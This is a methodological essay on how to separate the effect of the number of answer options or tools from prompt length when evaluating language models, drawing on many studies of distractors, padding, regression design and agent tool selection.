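Weaker distractors raised F1 by 0.057 and 0.068. These gains are about as large as the differences Levy and colleagues found between document counts, although the models and questions differed. A modest change in distractor strength could therefore create an apparent effect of option count or hide a real one.

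The gain also depended on excerpt length. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's gain in F1 shrank to 0.020 and its gain in exact answers disappeared. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts include more of the context that supports the answer, which makes the right excerpt easier to recognise. Extension and shortening change the length of every item, by a factor of 25 in the 2,400-token example, so each distractor may do less harm in a short list just because the items there are longer.

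Even one strong distractor can lower accuracy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* describes a retrieval test in which every prompt had 50 distractors, and between 0 and 50 of them closely resembled the target. Accuracy was 100% with no lookalikes, 67% with one and 33% with two. If the model chose evenly between the target and its lookalikes, accuracy would be 50% with one and 33% with two, so ambiguity may explain part of the loss, as with Liu's rival codes. The samples were also small, with only 15 trials at 50 lookalikes. Still, as with Laya, a longer random list may lower accuracy just because it is more likely to include one strong distractor.

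*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) includes the reverse test, which shrinks the prompt from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Scores rose as the prompt got shorter, and the share of hard distractors made little difference. The paper attributes the improvement to length, but the experimenters shortened the prompts by removing distractors, so their number also fell roughly fivefold. Replacing the removed text with neutral filler would have shown how much of the improvement came from having fewer distractors.

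### Filler between the items

Filler leaves the options unchanged at every N, so a 22-token sentence stays 22 tokens long. This avoids the problems of rewriting, but filler that comes after an option can look like part of it, and the filler between options is longest in the lists with the fewest options.

Liu used a version of this design with statements about secret codes. Some prompts contained zero to five extra statements in the same format as the relevant one but about other nouns, and neutral text filled the remaining space to keep the prompt length fixed. The number of extra statements explained at most 0.3% of the variance in the models' losses. This result covers only up to five extra statements, so it may not hold for a hundred.

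Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested the effect of filler inside the items, using much longer lists. They gave models up to 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive ones. They first checked that the models could handle each item alone. Accuracy fell gradually as the lists grew, then sharply on the longest ones, and every model scored below 20% at 2,000 items.

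A test of prompt length added irrelevant sentences to every item, which raised the average from 136 to 326 tokens per item. Accuracy at each item count stayed about the same, and it made little difference whether the filler came at the start, in the middle or at the end of an item. These results allow a rough length-matched comparison. A hundred items with filler take up about 32,600 tokens, while two hundred without it take up about 27,200, so accuracy can be lower on the longer list even when its prompt is shorter.

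Labels in the prompt marked where the irrelevant text began and ended, which probably made it easy to ignore. The task also differs from multiple choice because each added item means more work for the model. A model that is right about each item 99.9% of the time gets every item right in 90% of lists of 100 but only 14% of lists of 2,000. Unless errors cancel out, its totals will be wrong for at least 10% of the shorter lists and 86% of the longer ones, even if the items don't interfere with each other. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is good evidence that length isn't the main cause of the collapse, but weak evidence that models struggle to choose among many options.

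### Changing the length of an option can give away the answer

Extension and shortening work only if an option's length doesn't affect whether the model picks it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stress Testing Generalization* that it does. They asked GPT-4o to lengthen the options in two multiple-choice benchmarks without adding hints. For example, "Paris" became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine." They then replaced either the correct option or one wrong option with its longer version. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

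| Model | Original options | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The smallest model's score rose by 29 points or fell by 24, depending on which option was longer. The number of options and the facts needed to answer were the same throughout. Larger models were less affected, but even GPT-4o's score differed by 6 points between the two conditions. The size of the change also depended on how much longer the option was. Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.5 points when the correct option had at most 10 words, and 18.5 when it had at least 20.

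A human check of 100 rewritten questions found only one whose meaning had changed. But GPT-4o could see which answer was correct when it rewrote the options, so it may have made the correct ones slightly more convincing without adding an obvious hint.

Models don't simply prefer long options. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the wrong options but not the correct one, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o scored about the same as on the original questions, and Llama 3.1 70B improved from 78.8% to 82.4%, possibly because the only short option stood out. Zhao and colleagues did not publish scores for questions with all the options lengthened, the condition closest to a careful extension design. Their results show that uneven lengthening is harmful, so experimenters should at least make the options in each question nearly equal in length.

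Shortening can instead remove text that helps the model recognise the right answer. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) kept the distractors at about 20,000 tokens and varied the size of the passage that contained the answer. For biomedical questions, the smallest passage was a single sentence, and the largest also included a database query and the rows it returned. GPT-4o scored 77% with the smallest passage and 98% with the largest, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% and 73%. Without distractors, both models scored at least 96% with either passage, so the smallest one contained enough information.

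The large passages often repeated the answer, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Shortening options to keep the prompt length fixed may remove text that restates or supports the key fact. Part of the drop at high N could therefore come from correct options becoming harder to recognise. In the extreme case, shortening removes the words that identify an option, as Laya's default setting did.

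### Matching the position of the correct option

Randomly shuffling the options doesn't fully equalize the correct option's average position across option counts, even when the prompts are equally long. In the 2,400-token example, the correct option starts after an average of 1,025 tokens with 4 options, 1,245 with 20, and 1,289 with 100. This is because the last of four long options starts much earlier than the last of a hundred short ones.

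The experimenter can remove this difference by choosing the positions. Options start every 550 tokens at N = 4, every 110 at N = 20 and every 22 at N = 100, so some starting points occur in all three lists:

| Tokens before the correct option | Position among 4 | Position among 20 | Position among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 750 | 2nd | 6th | 26th |
| 1,300 | 3rd | 11th | 51st |
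| 1,850 | 4th | 16th | 76th |

Using each row equally often matches the average position. If each extended option starts with the original 22-token sentence and puts the extra text or filler after it, the sentence's distance from the question also matches, whether the question comes before or after the list.

The number of distractors before the correct option still differs (2, 10 and 50 in the third row). EXAONE's results on the Korean lists suggest that this number matters more than the distance in tokens. In an experiment with 80 options, Lin and colleagues identified the distractor the model chose when the correct option was missing, then inserted the correct option at different points in the list. The later it came, the more often the model still chose that distractor. Adding distractors before the correct option is therefore one way a longer list lowers accuracy, and it belongs in the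 direct effect of option count. Reporting accuracy separately for each row would show how much of the loss depends on these earlier distractors, since the first row has none at any N.

The effect of position also depends on the option's length. When Bianchi and colleagues moved the small biomedical passage from the start of the prompt to near the end, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 94% to 33%. With the large passage, it fell only from 84% to 65%. So if options get shorter as N grows, late positions will probably reduce accuracy more in lists with more options, even when positions are perfectly matched.

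### Marking only some options as eligible

The eligible-subset design avoids most of these problems because every prompt contains the same 100 options in the same order. An experimenter could put "open" or "closed" before each option, provided both words have the same number of tokens, and tell the model to choose only from the open ones. The correct option is always open and stays in the same place. No published language model study seems to have varied the number of options this way.

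Psychologists use a similar design to study visual search. They show the same number of objects in every trial and use cues to mark the locations that could contain the target. If errors increase when the cues mark more locations, a more crowded display can't be the reason. Research on recognition memory shows why such controls matter. People usually recognise words less accurately after studying a longer list, but longer lists also tend to involve a longer delay before the test and more time for attention to lapse. When experimenters controlled for these differences, the list-length effect shrank, and in some experiments with words it disappeared.

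The main uncertainty is whether language models can disregard closed options. Ma and Du (2023), in *PoE*, had a model rule out unlikely options, then replaced the text of those options with a placeholder and told the model to ignore them. They list as a limitation that the model still took the masked options into account, but they judged that deleting them would have made a negligible difference. However, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, tested two models on two datasets and found that accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher when they deleted the ruled-out options and relabelled the rest than when they replaced the ruled-out options with a placeholder. If an empty placeholder can lower accuracy, a closed option with its full text probably can too.

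The design also makes the chance level uncertain. With 4 open options out of 100, a random guesser scores 25% if it obeys the marks and 1% if it ignores them. The experimenter should therefore record how often the model picks a closed option. If it does so often, the test measures both how well the model follows the marks and how well it chooses.

A flat curve in this design would not prove that long lists are harmless. The model reads all 100 sentences even when only 4 are open, so any harm from reading similar sentences is present at every N. Comparing three prompts of equal length would separate this harm from the effect of having more choices:

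1. 4 options and neutral filler.
2. 4 open options and 96 closed ones.
3. 100 open options.

The drop in accuracy from prompt 1 to prompt 2 is the effect of reading 96 similar sentences that the model is not allowed to choose, plus any difficulty with the marks. The drop from prompt 2 to prompt 3 is the effect of allowing the model to choose them. The two drops add up to the direct effect of option count at that length, as long as the filler is neutral and all three prompts use the same marks.

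## How can the two effects be estimated together?

A comparison at one prompt length gives the direct effect of option count only at that length. To find out whether the effect changes with length, an experimenter can use a crossed design, running the same questions at every feasible combination of several option counts and several prompt lengths. A single statistical model can then estimate both effects from all the results.

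### A grid with an empty corner

In the easier Korean prompts, each option takes up 22 tokens, and the instructions and question together take up 173. Prompts with 4, 20 and 100 options need at least 262, 611 and 2,390 tokens. Crossing these option counts with target lengths of 625, 2,500 and 10,000 tokens gives a grid of nine cells. Padding can bring the prompts in eight cells up to the target length, but the ninth has to stay empty because 100 options don't fit into 625 tokens.

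Shorter options would make it possible to test many options in a short prompt. A hundred category names of 4 tokens each take up only 400 tokens. But sorting messages into named categories is a different task from finding a misspelled sentence, so results from the first might not apply to the second.

Liu's experiment on secret codes also lacks one combination of prompt length and rival codes. Of the 512-token prompts with competing statements, 42% to 48% contained no rival code for the noun in question, but every such prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a long stretch of similar statements has when none of them contradicts the answer.

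### What the model estimates

A suitable model for the grid is

log-odds of a correct answer = question term + β log N + γ log L + δ (log N × log L)

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. It helps to measure N and L as multiples of their values in a reference prompt, here 4 options and 2,500 tokens, so that both logarithms are zero for that prompt. β then describes the effect of option count in a 2,500-token prompt rather than in a one-token prompt.

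- The question term is the log-odds for a particular question in the reference prompt. It absorbs differences in difficulty between questions.
- β is the effect of option count at 2,500 tokens. Doubling N multiplies the odds by 2^β.
- γ is the effect of length with 4 options. Doubling L multiplies the odds by 2^γ.
- δ is the interaction, which is how much the effect of length changes as options are added. With N options, the effect of length is γ + δ log(N/4).

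β includes the fall in the chance level. A random guesser has odds of 1 to N − 1, which gives a β of about −1.1 between 4 and 100 options. Replacing log N with log(N − 1) makes β directly comparable with the slope of the option-count law.

Here is an invented grid in which length does harm only when there are many options:

| Options | 625 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
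| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 82% | 76% |
| 100 | impossible | 69% | 53% |

The coefficients are β = −0.43, γ = 0 and δ = −0.16. Making the prompt four times as long leaves the odds unchanged when there are 4 options. It divides the odds by 1.4 when there are 20 options and halves them when there are 100.

Accuracy with 4 options is 90% at every prompt length, but with 100 options it falls as the prompt gets longer. A company with 100 categories that lengthened its descriptions until the prompt grew from 2,500 to 10,000 tokens would see accuracy drop from 69% to 53%. The direct effect of going from 4 to 100 options is therefore a loss of 21 percentage points at 2,500 tokens and 37 at 10,000. An experimenter who padded only the 4-option prompts would miss this difference and might conclude that length is harmless at any number of options.

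The value of γ also depends on the reference prompt. With 20 options as the reference, the same grid gives γ = −0.25. A length coefficient of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the reference option count.

A ceiling effect can make length look more harmful at some option counts than at others even when δ is zero. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, checked for this in a similar regression on 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They studied properties of the evidence, such as how widely the necessary passages were scattered, rather than option count.

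Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length was associated with a loss of 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points when it was scattered. A model with no interaction term would produce a gap of only 0.1 points between those losses, so most of the 0.9-point gap reflects an interaction on the log-odds scale. But each question came with only one document, so longer documents also came with different questions. Qin and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. A crossed design avoids this problem by using every question at every length.

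*MUDDLE* (2026) crossed two context sizes with two types of distractor document. For GPT-5 mini, on-topic documents did more harm than random ones of the same length, and the difference was larger in the longer context. The effect was small and varied between models, so it is only weak evidence of an interaction.

### Why regression can't rescue a plain sweep

The same model, even without its interaction term, fails on a plain sweep. Across the five prompt sizes in Lee and Son's easier pool, the correlation between log N and log L is 0.99. Correlated predictors make each other's coefficients less certain, by a factor called the variance inflation factor:

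1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The standard errors are about seven times as large as they would be with uncorrelated predictors, so an experimenter would need about 50 times as many questions to compensate. In the eight usable cells of the grid above, the correlation is 0.23 and the variance rises by only 6%.

A worse problem would remain even with unlimited questions. The correlation between log L and log N is below 1 only because the instructions and question take up a fixed number of tokens, which makes log L curve slightly when plotted against log N. The regression relies on that slight curve to separate the two effects, so anything else that bends the accuracy curve can be mistaken for an effect of length.

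Suppose a model follows the option-count law exactly, with a slope of 0.8 on log(N − 1), and prompt length has no effect. Regressing its log-odds on log N and log L at the five Korean prompt sizes, by ordinary least squares, gives coefficients of −1.09 for log N and +0.32 for log L, so doubling the prompt length appears to raise the odds of a correct answer by 25%. This false effect comes entirely from using log N instead of log(N − 1). Checking the fit would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted log-odds are within 0.01 of the true ones at all five points. In the eight-cell grid, the same mistake produces a length coefficient below 0.01.

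Researchers sometimes attribute such a curve to length instead of count. *COHERENCE* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on documents that mix text and images, using the number of images as a proxy for context length. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points per image, which the paper interprets as the effect of longer context. The same data would also support the claim that more images make the task harder.

Not every crossed design separates count from length. In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models logic puzzles and independently varied the difficulty, the number of statements and the share of statements about the person in the question. The number of statements, which they call "task length" and varied from 20 to 250, was the dominant cause of failure. But each added statement also adds tokens. Padding the shorter puzzles would have let them vary prompt length separately from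 the number of statements.

### Comparing each question with itself

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 100 options each, scoring 70% in the shorter prompt and 68% in the padded one. If the analyst treats these as scores on two separate sets of questions, the 2-point loss has a standard error of about 2.1 points and could easily be chance. But the questions are the same, and most answers probably didn't change. If 40 questions went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that changed, gives

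(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

A paired difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, given its standard error of 0.8 points. The question term in the regression accounts for differences between questions, as pairing does, but across every combination of option count and prompt length.

Repeated trials of one question need care as well, because they are not independent. Lee and Son ran 30,000 trials at each option count, but with only 30 misspelled sentences. If there are m trials per sentence and the correlation between trials of the same sentence is ρ, the effective number of independent trials is

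total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If we assume ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 trials carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and running more trials on the same sentences would add almost nothing. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling.

The standard remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping all trials and grid cells of a question together. Sometimes this is not enough. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied models that sort texts into categories, where texts with the same correct category tend to succeed or fail together. In a stress test with a true average effect of zero, intervals calculated as if the texts were independent excluded zero 38% to 46% of the time. Bodner therefore resampled whole categories.

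The question terms can be treated as random draws from one distribution, which makes the regression a mixed-effects model. Such models don't always converge. Rajput and colleagues' model didn't, so they fitted a separate slope on the logarithm of option count for each question, averaged the slopes, and resampled the questions to get an interval for the average. This method also works for a crossed design if every question appears in enough cells.

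### When is a length effect absent?

If padding makes no significant difference, either length has no meaningful effect or the data are too few or too noisy to detect one. Concluding from such a result that there is no effect is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

Suppose that on a 200-question test, padding turns 13 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right. McNemar's test shows no significant change in accuracy, but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −5 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with a considerable loss.

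An equivalence test checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against a loss larger than some margin and one against a gain larger than that margin. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would matter and setting it in advance.

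If a model loses 30 points between 4 and 100 options, a 3-point margin would limit the effect of length to about a tenth of that loss. The 200-question experiment cannot rule out a larger effect. With 2,000 questions and the same rates of change, the interval would run from −2.3 to +0.3 points, and the experimenter could conclude that any effect of that padding, at that option count, is smaller than 3 points.

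If nobody set a margin beforehand, the result can still rule out large effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins calculated from the data "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence. The 200-question result excludes losses of more than about 5 points, but it doesn't show that length is harmless.

An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared English and Korean puzzles and, using McNemar's test, found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, all well within its chosen margin of 10. That margin would be too wide to be useful for testing padding in a sweep where accuracy falls by only 12 points.

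When option count and length interact, the experimenter needs an equivalence test for length at each option count. In the invented grid, the test would pass at 4 options with any margin, given enough questions, but at 100 options greater length lowers the score by 16 points.

### Counting up to 2,000 instances

In a large study, Chen and colleagues varied the number of items and the length of the prompt separately, but asked models to compute totals rather than choose between options. They tested sixteen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight tasks, such as adding up the answers to arithmetic questions and counting news articles about technology. Each prompt contained between 2 and 2,000 items, which they call instances, with five random samples at each count.

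To keep hard instances from causing the failures, the researchers first tested a set of comparison models on single instances, usually 2,500 per task, and kept only those that every model got right. Average success rates across all tasks and instance counts ranged from 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 82% for GPT-5. No model exceeded 40% with 1,000 instances or more.

The length test used only the cheaper and open models, apparently twelve of them, on seven tasks with at most 1,000 instances. Padding the instances left success rates at each count broadly the same, even though 100 padded instances made a longer prompt than 200 plain ones. Varying the count without padding can't provide this comparison, because the prompt gets longer as the count rises.

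Chen and colleagues also calculated rank correlations with the success rate, adding samples of the longest and shortest instances to widen the range of lengths. The correlation was −0.61 for the number of instances and −0.37 for prompt length. These correlations don't separate the two effects. Prompts with more instances are also longer, so the first correlation includes any harm from length. The second combines tasks whose instances range from arithmetic questions of about 5 words to news articles of about 371, so a long prompt may contain either many instances or a few long ones.

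The correlations between length and success at a fixed number of instances are more informative:

| Instances | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.05 |

None of the correlations is significant, but Chen and colleagues did not run equivalence tests, and the data are consistent with a weak harmful effect of length. The published p-values imply about 250 data points at the lower instance counts and 180 at 1,000 instances, where the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.09.

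Pooling the tasks could also hide such an effect. Twelve models, seven tasks and three kinds of sample would give the roughly 250 points in each correlation, so each correlation probably compares different tasks. Arithmetic had the shortest instances in the length test and was the hardest task at low counts. This pushes the correlation between length and success upwards and could cancel out a real loss within each task. Calculating the correlations separately for each task, or adding a task term to a regression, would remove this problem.

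The range of lengths at a fixed count is narrow too. Padding made the average instance 2.4 times as long, while the number of instances varied by a factor of 500. If padding had lowered a success rate from 70% to 68%, the rate would still look broadly unchanged. But if the log-odds kept falling at that rate with each doubling of length, making the prompt 500 times as long would lower the success rate from 70% to about 55%. Length could then account for a noticeable part of the decline, though probably not most of it.

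Adding filler to every instance also leaves count and length closely tied, because a prompt with more instances gets more filler. Calculated from average lengths, the correlation between log N and log L across the plain and padded prompts is about 0.98, and the variance inflation factor is about 22. Padding all the prompts to a few fixed totals, such as 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, would separate the two much better. For some tasks, the averages understate how well the filler separates count from length, because about 190 extra tokens make a news article only moderately longer but an arithmetic question many times longer.

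*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found a similar result with a larger difference in item length. At the same number of items, models were 7 to 24 points more accurate at counting random strings than other items, although each string had about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also more distinctive, which may have offset some of the harm from length.

All this evidence comes from tasks in which every item affects the answer. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the instances, success rates barely changed. But in a long list of answer options, the position of the correct one can matter a great deal.

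A model that works through the instances one by one also has to write more as the list grows. Chen and colleagues limited each reply to 20,000 tokens, or ten tokens per instance in a list of 2,000. When they asked for a label for every instance as well as the total, their script couldn't parse nearly 30% of the replies at 2,000 instances. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the amount of output required, which rises with the number of instances but doesn't change when they are padded. By contrast, a model that chooses among 100 options has to return only one number.

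## Does the same problem arise when agents choose among tools?

Yes, and length is harder to rule out there, because each added tool can lengthen the prompt by hundreds of tokens. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions such as sending a message or looking up an order. Its prompt usually describes every tool it may call, including the tool's name, purpose and inputs. Most of these descriptions are in JSON, a format designed for programs to read. In a sweep, N is the number of tools in the prompt, and the distractors are the tools the task doesn't need.

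Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an engineering post from November 2025, gives an example in which 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool* repeats the figure and links to the post. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Service | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
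| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

Another documentation page, Anthropic's *Tool search*, gives a lower estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, or 200 to 400 each. Going from 4 tools to 100 adds about 19,000 tokens at 200 tokens per tool, and about 91,000 at 950 tokens per tool. Going from 4 options to 100 added only about 2,100 tokens to the easier Korean prompts. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found small average losses, but their result covers only 10,000 tokens of padding, so it may not apply to long tool lists.

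Tool descriptions can also make up nearly the whole prompt. In another example from Anthropic's post, they take up 72,000 of the prompt's 77,000 tokens. Doubling the number of tools in such a prompt nearly doubles its length, whereas going from four Korean sentences to eight lengthens the prompt by only a third. The average length of a tool description varies between services, and Slack's 11 tools take up almost as many tokens as GitHub's 35. An experimenter could use such differences to build lists of equal length with different numbers of tools, although the tools would differ too.

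### Sweeps that let the prompt grow

*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write requests for about 2,800 tools in the style of different users, from novices to experts. The study gave three models 500 requests, each with one correct tool and 9, 49 or 99 distractors. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored about 98% with 10 tools, 92% to 94% with 50, and 88% to 89% with 100. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains almost none of this loss, because the models rarely guessed.

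The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from length. Laddha and colleagues don't give token counts, but they also tested Gemini with 2,000 tools in a context window of one million tokens. To fit, the tool descriptions must average at most about 500 tokens, so 100 tools would take up at most about 50,000. The increase could be as large as 45,000 tokens, which is enough to matter for some models.

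Neither option count nor prompt length easily explains Gemini's results on longer lists. It scored 87.4% with 500 tools and 65% with 2,000. Its accuracy fell by less than a point between 100 and 500 tools, although the list became five times as long. The option-count law, fitted to Gemini's scores at 10 and 100 tools, predicts 64% at 500. A steady effect of count or length would have caused a larger drop between 100 and 500, so the two runs may have differed in some other way.

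Another test by Laddha and colleagues shows how much the choice of distractors matters. A search program picked the 10 tools whose descriptions best matched each request. The correct tool was among them 87.6% of the time, and Gemini's overall accuracy was 76%. So when the correct tool was listed, Gemini chose it about 87% of the time, compared with 98.4% when the other nine tools were random. Both lists had 10 tools and were probably of similar length. Replacing random distractors with similar ones lowered accuracy about as much as adding 90 random tools, although the two tests didn't use exactly the same requests.

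More tools can also raise accuracy. In *TimeART*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 21 time-series analysis tools, such as a forecaster and an anomaly detector. They compared the original model with a version they had trained to use the tools.

| Tools | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| 10 | 42.1% | 53.7% |
| 15 | 39.8% | 55.2% |
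| 21 | 40.3% | 57.1% |

After training, accuracy no longer fell with longer lists, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' test. But here the added tools aren't pure distractors. A forecaster or a correlation tool lets the model answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, so the trained model's gain partly reflects new abilities. Part of the gain may also come from training, because a model that has learned to use 21 tools is at a disadvantage when most are missing.

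The original model's 3-point loss is the net result of the same benefit and any harm from the longer list. Wu and colleagues say the loss fits both an overloaded context and difficulty in choosing, and their data can't separate the two. They had people judge individual tool calls made with all 21 tools available. The original model chose a suitable tool 62% of the time with the help of a few examples in the prompt, and the trained model did so 85% of the time. Repeating this with five tools would show whether the original model's choices get worse as the list grows.

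### All the tools or only the necessary ones

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) compares a full list of 100 tools with a list of only the tools needed for each question. The questions are about data tables, and the harder ones often take more than 15 tool calls. The researchers identified the necessary tools by taking a correct solution from one of two strong models and keeping the tools it used. The table shows accuracy for four of the eight models.

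| Model | Easy, necessary tools | Easy, all 100 | Hard, necessary tools | Hard, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.0% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The four large models did better with all 100 tools in 11 of 12 comparisons. A tool that one solution doesn't need may still offer another route to the answer or help a model recover from a mistake. The full list can therefore help a large model overall even if reading about 100 tools or choosing among them does some harm.

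The extra tools hurt the small models far more than they helped. K and colleagues attribute this to a harder choice and a longer context, and note that the full list adds both. Padding the short list to the same length would separate the two effects.

### Prompts that no longer fit

Long tool descriptions can also push the longest prompts past the context limit. In *SLCA-GRPO*, a paper on training models to use tools, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 4,000 questions and added tools from a pool of 1,568, always keeping the correct tools in the list. In one version, they added random tools, and in the other, they added the tools whose descriptions were most similar to those of the correct tools. They skipped any prompt longer than 32,768 tokens, counted with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer.

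The table gives the results for their own 7-billion-parameter model. Success means a score of at least 0.9 for matching the reference tool calls and their inputs.

| Tools | Random: tokens | Random: questions left | Random: success | Similar: tokens | Similar: questions left | Similar: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,614 | 3,980 | 70.3% | 3,693 | 3,959 | 38.6% |
| 50 | 11,064 | 3,882 | 63.8% | 8,522 | 3,793 | 34.5% |
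| 100 | 17,177 | 2,607 | 57.8% | 14,483 | 3,023 | 33.0% |
| 150 | 23,635 | 443 | 51.3% | 20,609 | 2,034 | 28.2% |

With 150 random tools, only 11% of the questions remain, and we can infer very little about the other 89% from the 51.3% success rate. The model's rate on the full set could be anywhere from 6%, if it failed on all the missing questions, to 95%, if it succeeded on all of them. Zhan and colleagues state that these scores cover only the remaining prompts, and they treat 150 tools as a stress test.

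The remaining questions aren't a random sample either, because prompts with long tool descriptions are the most likely to exceed the limit. The average prompt grew by 215 tokens per added tool between 20 and 50 random tools, but by only 122 between 50 and 100, although the tools came from the same pool. If tools with long descriptions are also harder to use, the remaining questions get easier as N rises, and the curve falls too slowly. Comparing list lengths only on questions that fit within the limit at every length would keep the questions the same, but the sample would be much smaller.

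Prompt length also confounds the comparison between the two kinds of distractor. At every N, the prompts with similar tools are 13% to 23% shorter than those with random tools, yet success is 23 to 32 points lower. Someone who looked only at length and success at a fixed N would conclude that longer prompts help. If longer prompts do lower this model's success, the comparison also understates the harm from similar distractors, because length reduces success more with the random lists.

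The model did better with 150 random tools in 23,635 tokens than with 20 similar tools in 3,693. Some of that difference may come from ambiguity in the task, as with Liu's rival codes. A tool chosen for its similarity to the correct one may do the same job, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their score can undervalue valid alternatives to the reference calls.

### How to score a shortlist

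Many agents don't see the full catalogue of tools. A search program ranks the tools by how well they match the request, and the model sees only the top few. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the correct tool, but even a random list would contain it more often if it were longer. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a score called Bits-over-Random:

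Bits-over-Random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist of N tools contains a correct tool, and P_rand is the share expected from a random list of the same length. If only one of the M tools in the catalogue is correct, P_rand is N/M. If several are correct, P_rand is one minus the probability that a random list contains none of them.

If the catalogue has 370 tools and the shortlist has 5, P_rand is 5/370, or 1.35%. A shortlist that contains the correct tool for 84.2% of requests does so 62 times as often as a random list, so it scores log₂(62), or about 6 bits. Each bit means the success rate doubles relative to chance. Once P_obs stops rising, doubling the shortlist's length lowers the score by one bit. Showing all 370 tools scores 0 bits, because a random list of 370 would also contain the correct tool.

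Chance-normalised accuracy corrects the model's final choice for guessing, while Bits-over-Random evaluates only the search program. Bits-over-Random also ignores description length, so five tools described in 200 tokens each get the same score as five described in 1,900 tokens each. The score therefore can't separate the effect of tool count from the effect of length.

### Do shorter shortlists help the model choose?

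In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) used the score to train a small program that goes down the ranked list and decides where to stop. They tested its lists on 120 requests with a catalogue of 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose exactly one tool from each list.

| Measure | Adaptive list, 2.2 tools on average | Always 5 tools |
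|---|---|---|
| List contains the correct tool | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude chooses it when the list contains it | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude chooses it, all requests | 71.7% | 73.3% |

The 93.1% and 87.1% figures suggest that shorter lists help Claude choose, but they cover different requests. The adaptive lists more often left out the correct tool when the search program had ranked it lower, and the comparison excluded those requests.

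Splitting the results by difficulty allows a fairer comparison. For 78 requests, the correct tool ranked first, so every list contained it. Claude chose it about 75 times with the adaptive lists and 74 times with the five-tool lists. For another 23 requests, the correct tool ranked second to fifth. Claude chose it 14 times with the five-tool lists, which always contained it, and about 11 times with the adaptive lists, which often ended before reaching it. The 6-point advantage therefore comes at least partly from leaving out harder requests.

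Any real advantage could still come from either having fewer tools or a shorter prompt, because removing a tool also removes its description. Repantis and colleagues use an estimate of about 200 tokens per tool, so going from 5 tools to 2.2 removes about 560 tokens. A change that small is unlikely to matter much on average, so having fewer tools to choose from is the more plausible cause.

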